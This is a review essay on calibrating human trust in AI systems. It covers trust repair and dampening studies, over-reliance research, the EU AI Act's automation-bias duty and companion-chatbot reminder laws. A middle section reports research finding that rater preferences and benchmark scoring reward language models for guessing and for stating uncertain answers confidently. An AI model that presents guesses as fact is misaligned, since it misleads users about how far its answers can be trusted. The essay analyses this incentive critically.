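Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that some papers concentrated on overtrust and warned that researchers often overlooked undertrust. The two reviews cover different literatures. Mehrotra and colleagues included only papers that defined appropriate trust or a similar concept, and researchers who start from that concept are probably more likely to worry about too much trust.

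The emphasis also varies by field. For *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) selected 96 studies that compared users' trust with a system's capability. They left out many health papers whose researchers tried to raise trust regardless of what the system could do. But researchers on automated driving had made many attempts to reduce unwarranted trust.

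None of these reviews counts studies of dampening against studies of repair, so they don't show how large the imbalance is. A count would also depend heavily on the search terms used. Wischnewski and colleagues searched for "trust repair" and "overtrust", but not for "dampening", "over-reliance" or "complacency". Mehrotra and colleagues searched for "over-trust", but not for repair or over-reliance.

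### The same aim under other names

Researchers have tried for decades to stop people from relying too much on machines, usually calling the problem something such as automation bias, complacency or over-reliance. The 2023 review by Huang and Li shows that much of this work fits the wider definition of dampening. Their examples include the uncertain face displayed to drivers, the confidence display for pilots and the forcing functions of Buçinca and colleagues. The first two are older than the 2020 framework.

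Huang and Li pair dampening with "trust promoting", which is broader than repair because it also covers people who distrust a robot before it has done anything wrong. They call research on calibration fragmented and say that most studies deal with either too much trust or too little. They criticize researchers for treating the two problems separately, not for ignoring dampening in particular.

The case for a narrower research gap is stronger. De Visser and colleagues originally defined dampening as a reaction to a lucky success or an unnoticed error, and they wanted to follow trust over a long relationship. The CRiDiT testbed came close to this with its corrections to a chatbot's answers, but on a very small scale. Huang and Li note that trust raised by a pleasant surprise may need different treatment from trust built up gradually, and that earlier research had not distinguished the two.

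They also observe that most calibration studies measure trust at one stage rather than following how it develops. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 studies they reviewed. Pak and Rovira note that repair research also tends to look at short-term trust. Trust research in general therefore lacks long studies, while the lack of work on lucky successes and unnoticed errors is specific to dampening.

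### What repair studies have found

Studies of trust repair have surged, but their results are inconsistent. Esterwood and Robert sorted the findings by repair strategy in their 2022 review. The table leaves out findings that depended on circumstances such as timing.

| Strategy | Studies in which it repaired trust | Did not repair trust | Damaged trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 2 | 1 |
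| Denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Promise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same two researchers later combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared repair with doing nothing. Repair had a statistically significant effect, but Connor Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Apologies and explanations worked best, although explanations had mostly failed in the earlier tally. Small samples may explain the difference, because small studies often miss small effects. Two studies in the 2022 review that disagreed about the timing of explanations had only 39 and 18 participants.

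Denial has also had conflicting results. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that a robot regained trust by denying its mistake. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites work in which denial could be worse than attempting no repair, and adds that apologies, explanations and promises stop working as failures accumulate. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* describes an experiment in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

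Some of these failed repairs are good for users. People who stop accepting apologies from a robot that keeps failing are calibrating their trust, and a repair that always worked would create overtrust in an unreliable machine. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that a robot's expressions only partly restored beliefs about its reliability. It recommends that robots also offer evidence, such as a photograph of the workspace or a confidence score, so that users can check the result. That evidence would lower trust in a robot that was wrong, so it could be used for both repair and dampening.

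### Hidden errors and staged failures

None of these reviews involved asking researchers why they chose their topics. The reviews document several features of the research that could favour repair, but the idea that these features caused the imbalance is conjecture. For example, mixed results may encourage more repair studies as researchers look for the conditions that would explain them.

Trust repair has a visible trigger, the failure that lowered trust. Aroyo and colleagues point out that people who overtrust a system either do not notice its errors or do not adjust their trust afterwards.

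The lack of a visible trigger may limit dampening in everyday use, but it does less to explain what researchers study in the laboratory, where they control when the machine is wrong or right by luck. A researcher could have a classifier label a blurred photograph correctly by chance, tell half the participants that the label was right by chance, and record which of its answers each group accepted over the following weeks. Dampening does not always need an error, either. Huang and Li describe an experiment by Wullenkord and colleagues in which people believed less in robots' capacity for emotion after interacting with a real robot, while a control group's high opinion of robots did not change.

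Repair experiments usually begin with an obvious failure. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 300 people judged a simulated AI's identifications of shapes or animals. Some of the shapes and animals were familiar, so participants could easily see when the AI misidentified them. The AI was accurate in the first phase, inaccurate in the second and accurate again in the third. Before the third phase, it apologised, denied responsibility, promised to improve, announced that its model had been updated, or made no attempt at repair.

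Esterwood and Robert found similarly clear failures in other experiments, such as a robot dropping a package or leading someone to the wrong place. They found no study that deliberately obscured the cause of a failure. Researchers can stage failures without trying to repair trust afterwards, as Manzey's group in Berlin did to make operators more careful. But once a staged failure has lowered everyone's trust, trying to raise it again may seem the natural next step.

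### Treating higher trust as success

In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, announcing a model update repaired trust most effectively, raising it above its level before the errors. The AI was equally accurate in every group, so the differences in trust came from the messages. But this result does not show which message produced the best-calibrated trust. Participants who heard about the update may have trusted the AI too little at the start or too much at the end.

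Of the 22 studies in Esterwood and Robert's 2022 review, 19 measured trust or related behaviour such as compliance, and only two measured performance. If a rise in trust counts as success, a dampening method that works will look like a failure. The reviews show that studies measure success this way, but they don't show that this has discouraged anyone from studying dampening.

Overtrust is also hard to diagnose from trust ratings. Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers most often tested calibration by checking whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. Suppose people rate their trust as 6 out of 7 for a system that is right 90 percent of the time, and 5 for one that is right 60 percent of the time. The scores show that people can tell the two systems apart, but not whether 5 is too high for the less reliable one.

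Only 18 of the 96 studies compared people's reliance with ideal behaviour. In one of these, Jensen and colleagues used an automated aid's reliability to calculate how many images participants should have let it check. Participants who let it check more than that were relying on it too much. Behaviour can also differ from questionnaire answers. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair*, people's choices in a game showed more trust in a robot with a modern synthetic voice than in one with the default robot voice, but their answers indicated the opposite.

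Showing that dampening does not raise under-reliance can require a much larger experiment than showing that it lowers over-reliance. Suppose each question has two possible answers, an AI is right in 90 percent of its disagreements with users, and a warning cuts over-reliance in those disagreements from 60 to 40 percent. By the earlier formula, the warning reduces accuracy if under-reliance rises by more than about 2.2 percentage points.

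With a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, the researcher needs about 95 wrong answers in each group to show that over-reliance fell. If users reject 10 percent of right answers with or without the warning, ruling out a harmful rise in that rate takes about 2,250 right answers in each group. This AI gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so 95 wrong answers come with only 855 right ones. The experiment therefore has to be about 2.6 times as large as one that tests only for over-reliance, and larger still if each person makes many similar decisions.

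The extra work may discourage some researchers, though that too is conjecture. Bo and colleagues measured both rates in their test of disclaimers. Researchers who study trust repair should face the same work, because a message that raises trust can lead people to accept more wrong answers.

### Borrowing from human relationships

Repair researchers took their main strategies from studies of how people regain one another's trust (Esterwood and Robert; Pareek and colleagues). Apologies were the most common, appearing in 12 of the 22 studies in the 2022 review. These strategies gave researchers short scripts that they could easily add to a robot.

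It is less clear that borrowing from human relationships explains why researchers study repair more. Dampening also has a human model, in Gottman's research on couples, and a robot can deliver a caveat as easily as an apology. Perhaps apologising after a mistake is more familiar than telling someone to trust you less. Repair also had a head start, because its framework appeared two years earlier.

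Visser and colleagues suggest that researchers inherited a broader bias from theories of trust between people. Many studies of trust in AI build on the model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in which trust does not depend on being able to monitor the other party. Visser and colleagues argue that this model helps explain how to prevent disuse but is of little use for preventing overtrust, which depends on recognising reasons not to rely on a system.

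Visser and colleagues propose treating distrust as a separate attitude from trust, so that a person can trust a system highly and still watch for its errors. On this view, researchers who see distrust only as something to avoid will overlook its value as a safeguard. But Visser and colleagues acknowledge that few researchers have tested whether the two attitudes are separate, and that much of the work on the idea repeats common-sense assumptions.

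## Why developers seldom try to lower trust

A developer whose customers trust a product less may lose them to a competitor, a risk that researchers who study distrust don't face. It is hard to tell how much this risk explains developers' choices, because companies rarely say why they dropped a warning. There is stronger evidence that the usual ways of training and testing language models reward confident answers.

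### Competition for users

Sharma and colleagues could not determine why medical disclaimers had become so rare. Pataranutaporn thinks removing them makes people worry less about false medical advice and is "increasing the usage", as he put it in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*. He adds that companies free themselves of the obligation to give correct advice by leaving users to judge the answers. He is inferring these motives from outside the companies, without documentation. Competition can't be the whole explanation, since Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash competed for the same users and still put disclaimers on many of its answers about medical images.

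OpenAI writes in its release notes that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on problems that affect whether ChatGPT feels helpful or frustrating. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), about its published description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI writes that it aims to benefit users, not to maximise revenue or time on the site in ways that do them no good. Even if both statements are true, warnings could still disappear. Users may find caveats annoying, just as some object to interfaces that slow them down, and a developer who sincerely wants to help may cut the caveats without deciding to raise trust.

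However, users do not always prefer a confident chatbot. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people 11 conversations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily noticed an overconfident tone but often missed flattery and wordiness, which resemble ordinary chatbot behaviour. Most resisted the manipulation they recognised, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it when it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Seeing the two replies together probably made overconfidence easier to spot than in ordinary use, where people usually see only one.

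### Ratings that favour confident answers

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers commonly train it further on people's judgements of which answers are better. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this bias. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, who ran the trivia task with phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's", also examined data of this kind and found a bias against expressions of uncertainty.

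A rater who has checked an answer and found it right may reasonably prefer the version without a hedge. The problem arises when raters can't check the answer and choose the confident version anyway, because this rewards the model for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

### Tests that reward guessing

Public tests of language models, called benchmarks, have a similar effect. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability *c* of being right, guessing earns *c* points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. A model therefore gets its highest average score by always guessing.

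Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 four-option questions and can do no better than chance on the other 40. It scores 60 if it declines to answer those 40 and about 70 if it guesses. Its developer would move up a ranking by training it to guess, but users would see about 30 wrong answers instead of none.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained an invention. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then

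*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, and the model in the example would score 60 by declining and about 40 by guessing. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points.

Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, so the paper is a rare case of people inside a company describing an incentive to build overconfident models. But their proof covers only which answers maximise a score, not how much developers let benchmark scores influence training. Some tests also use other rules, such as Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, which already penalises wrong answers.

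Benchmarks also explain guessing better than they explain stating guesses as fact. On many tests, a model that answers "I'm not sure, but I think it's Lisbon" would earn full marks if the answer is Lisbon, so the hedge doesn't lower its score. Raters' preference for confident wording is a more likely reason that models leave the hedge out.

Models seldom hedge their wrong answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 25 percent of their wrong answers and 11 percent of their right ones. Their hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time, partly because the models did badly overall. The published rates imply that about 44 percent of all their answers were wrong. If they had been wrong 10 percent of the time and hedged at the same rates, only about one in five hedged answers would have been wrong.

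Some of the questions left out information that the model needed. Of 471 answers to these questions, only 27 first stated an assumption or mentioned the gap. Omitting this is a missed opportunity for selective dampening, because a short sentence such as "I assume you mean the 2020 edition" gives the reader something specific to check.

### The case for fewer warnings

Developers can reply that a better model deserves more trust. What happens when users and the system disagree partly supports this, because the more often the system is right, the more selective a warning has to be about which answers it leads users to doubt. A notice attached to every answer is unlikely to be selective enough, and users may also learn to skip it.

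Refusals have a more obvious drawback. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Nobody would have a use for such a model, though. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in February 2025, it argued that AI should let people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". That passage is about controversial subjects, not uncertainty, but a patient whose chatbot declines to explain a test result could also call the restriction arbitrary.

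These are good arguments against blanket warnings and routine refusals. They are much weaker against hedging only the answers most likely to be wrong, and such hedging is easier to justify if users have learned to expect accuracy. Greater accuracy also doesn't mean that trust is at the right level, since people overestimated the accuracy of the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested.

### What developers do instead

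The least demanding measure is a standing notice. ChatGPT has long displayed a disclaimer, in the sense used here, near the text box saying that it can make mistakes. Chatbots that search the web also link to their sources, which lets users check the answers. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, random hedges seemed to reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones because people checked. But all the answers in that experiment came with links, and people who saw no hedges still accepted most of the wrong answers, so many people apparently need a reason to click.

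OpenAI has given its models guidance on uncertainty since the first version of the Model Spec, in May 2024. That version ranked outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The ranking treats hedging as slightly worse than not hedging when the answer is right and slightly better when it is wrong, so the guidance works only if the model can estimate which is more likely. The ranking also does not include how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, and without those weights a model cannot work out whether to hedge a doubtful answer or withhold it.

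OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values that now underlie the company's guidance. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

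*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI says it wants the model to raise relevant information and consequences that the user has overlooked, for instance before the user sends an angry email. But the model should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision, which OpenAI describes as "risking paternalism or worse". The email example concerns the user's judgement, not trust in the model. Applied to trust, the same principle would allow a model to offer reasons against its own answer but not to withhold a good answer because the user seemed too trusting.

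These statements show what OpenAI says it wants. They don't reliably show how often ChatGPT admits doubt, because OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to the German site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

### Liability and professional buyers

Companies also have reasons to discourage overtrust. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) named protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of three goals, and the Autopilot verdict against Tesla shows how much a company can have to pay when a jury thinks it encouraged drivers to rely too much on its product.

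Liability may produce the wrong kind of warning, though. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to attach a disclaimer to every answer, since an answer without one could become evidence against it. These disclaimers may protect the company in court without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones.

Professional buyers might push for systems that express doubt selectively. A hospital or bank is harmed when its staff accept wrong answers, but it also pays for the time they spend on needless checks. It can test a system on past cases before buying it. Whether such buyers actually ask for selective doubt is conjecture.

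### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act directly addresses over-reliance. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, either by building in suitable measures or by specifying measures for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

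- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure

Under the original Act, these duties would begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

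The duty on automation bias covers only awareness, so a provider does not have to show that over-reliance falls. This is a weakness, because many of the engineering students in Berlin knew their aid could fail and still followed a wrong diagnosis. The other duties could do more if providers take them seriously. Overseers who understand where a system fails, and have the means and time to check it there, are better prepared than those who have only read about automation bias. The article does not cover most everyday conversations with chatbots.

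### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

A separate part of the AI Act requires a system that interacts directly with people to let them know it is AI, unless this is obvious. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, note that the exception may cover well-known chatbots and companions that users created themselves. New York and California require more of companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance.

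| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Every user, at the start of each session | Users whom the chatbot could reasonably mislead, and users known to be minors |
| Repeated reminders | Every user, at least every three hours | Known minors, at least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break |
| Enforcement | State attorney general | Lawsuits by people whom a violation has injured |

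New York requires a notice that the AI companion is a computer program unable to feel human emotions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund, as Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York's legislature has since passed another bill to protect children from companion chatbots, according to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*.

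The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York does not define when one interaction ends and another begins. Someone who talks to an AI companion for ten minutes every hour might see a notice each time, or only once every three hours if the operator treats the whole day as one conversation.

### Believing it is a person and believing it is right

These laws mainly address emotional attachment. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, justified her state's law by pointing to lonely young people who turn to AI for friendship (WSHU, 2025). Attachment is a different problem from overtrust in a machine's accuracy. People trust a calculator's sums completely even though they know it is not a person, and someone may be fond of a companion chatbot without ever thinking to ask it about tax.

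The two beliefs can still influence each other. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that very human-like dialogue can lead people to trust misinformation. *Technological folie à deux* suggests that this happens because people in conversation decide how far to change their minds by how certain the other speaker sounds, but a chatbot's confident tone may have little to do with its accuracy. People who respond to a chatbot as they would to a person will therefore tend to believe it too readily.

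However, people can defer to a machine without seeing it as a person. In the drone experiment, participants deferred to a machine with a text box almost as often as to a humanoid. Frei and Sparzynski add that knowing a chatbot is artificial can increase trust and make people disclose more, particularly if they are socially anxious. Telling a New Yorker that an AI companion has no feelings gives them no new reason to doubt its information about a medicine.

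Some proposals cover both problems. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* calls for regular reminders of a chatbot's limitations, its risks to mental health and the signs of dependence. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) also favours frequent reminders that users are talking to an AI system with clear limits. These reminders are disclaimers about the system's reliability as well as about its not being human, so users may grow used to them as they do to other disclaimers.

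### Whether the reminders help or harm

In February 2026, the health and media researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that mandatory reminders that a chatbot isn't human may not work and could harm isolated people. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their reasons. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions aren't human and become attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so reminders could strengthen it.

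They also fear that reminders will cause distress. Laestadius says that telling an isolated person that their one source of support is not human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". The two researchers warn that a reminder might even encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. A young person who died by suicide expressed that wish in their final message. This is a reason to test reminders carefully on vulnerable people before requiring them, although one such message does not show that reminders cause suicide.

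Taenyun Kim, a doctoral student who studies and uses chatbots, expected to feel lonelier after a reminder, according to The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026). Campos-Castillo told the newspaper that any added risks would affect people unequally, because some turn to chatbots when they lack social support or medical care.

The New York legislator Alex Bores defended reminders in May 2025, before this criticism appeared, and his argument answers part of it. He accepted that users know they are talking to an AI but said they "start to treat it like it is a human", according to BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025). He argued that a reminder interrupts this process before feelings develop. Evidence that attached users know they are talking to an AI is consistent with his argument, but it shows that knowledge alone does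 not prevent attachment. His case therefore depends on whether the interruption itself has an effect, and he offered no evidence that it does.

Researchers disagree most about when reminders should appear. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where attachment is most likely to grow. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may do the most harm to people who seek support because they are lonely, and less harm in calmer conversations. An experiment could randomly assign new users to reminders during emotional conversations, reminders at other times, or no reminders, then track their attachment and distress for several months. A three-hour timer runs regardless of the subject of the conversation, so it can interrupt a user when a reminder would do the most harm and miss a short, intense exchange.
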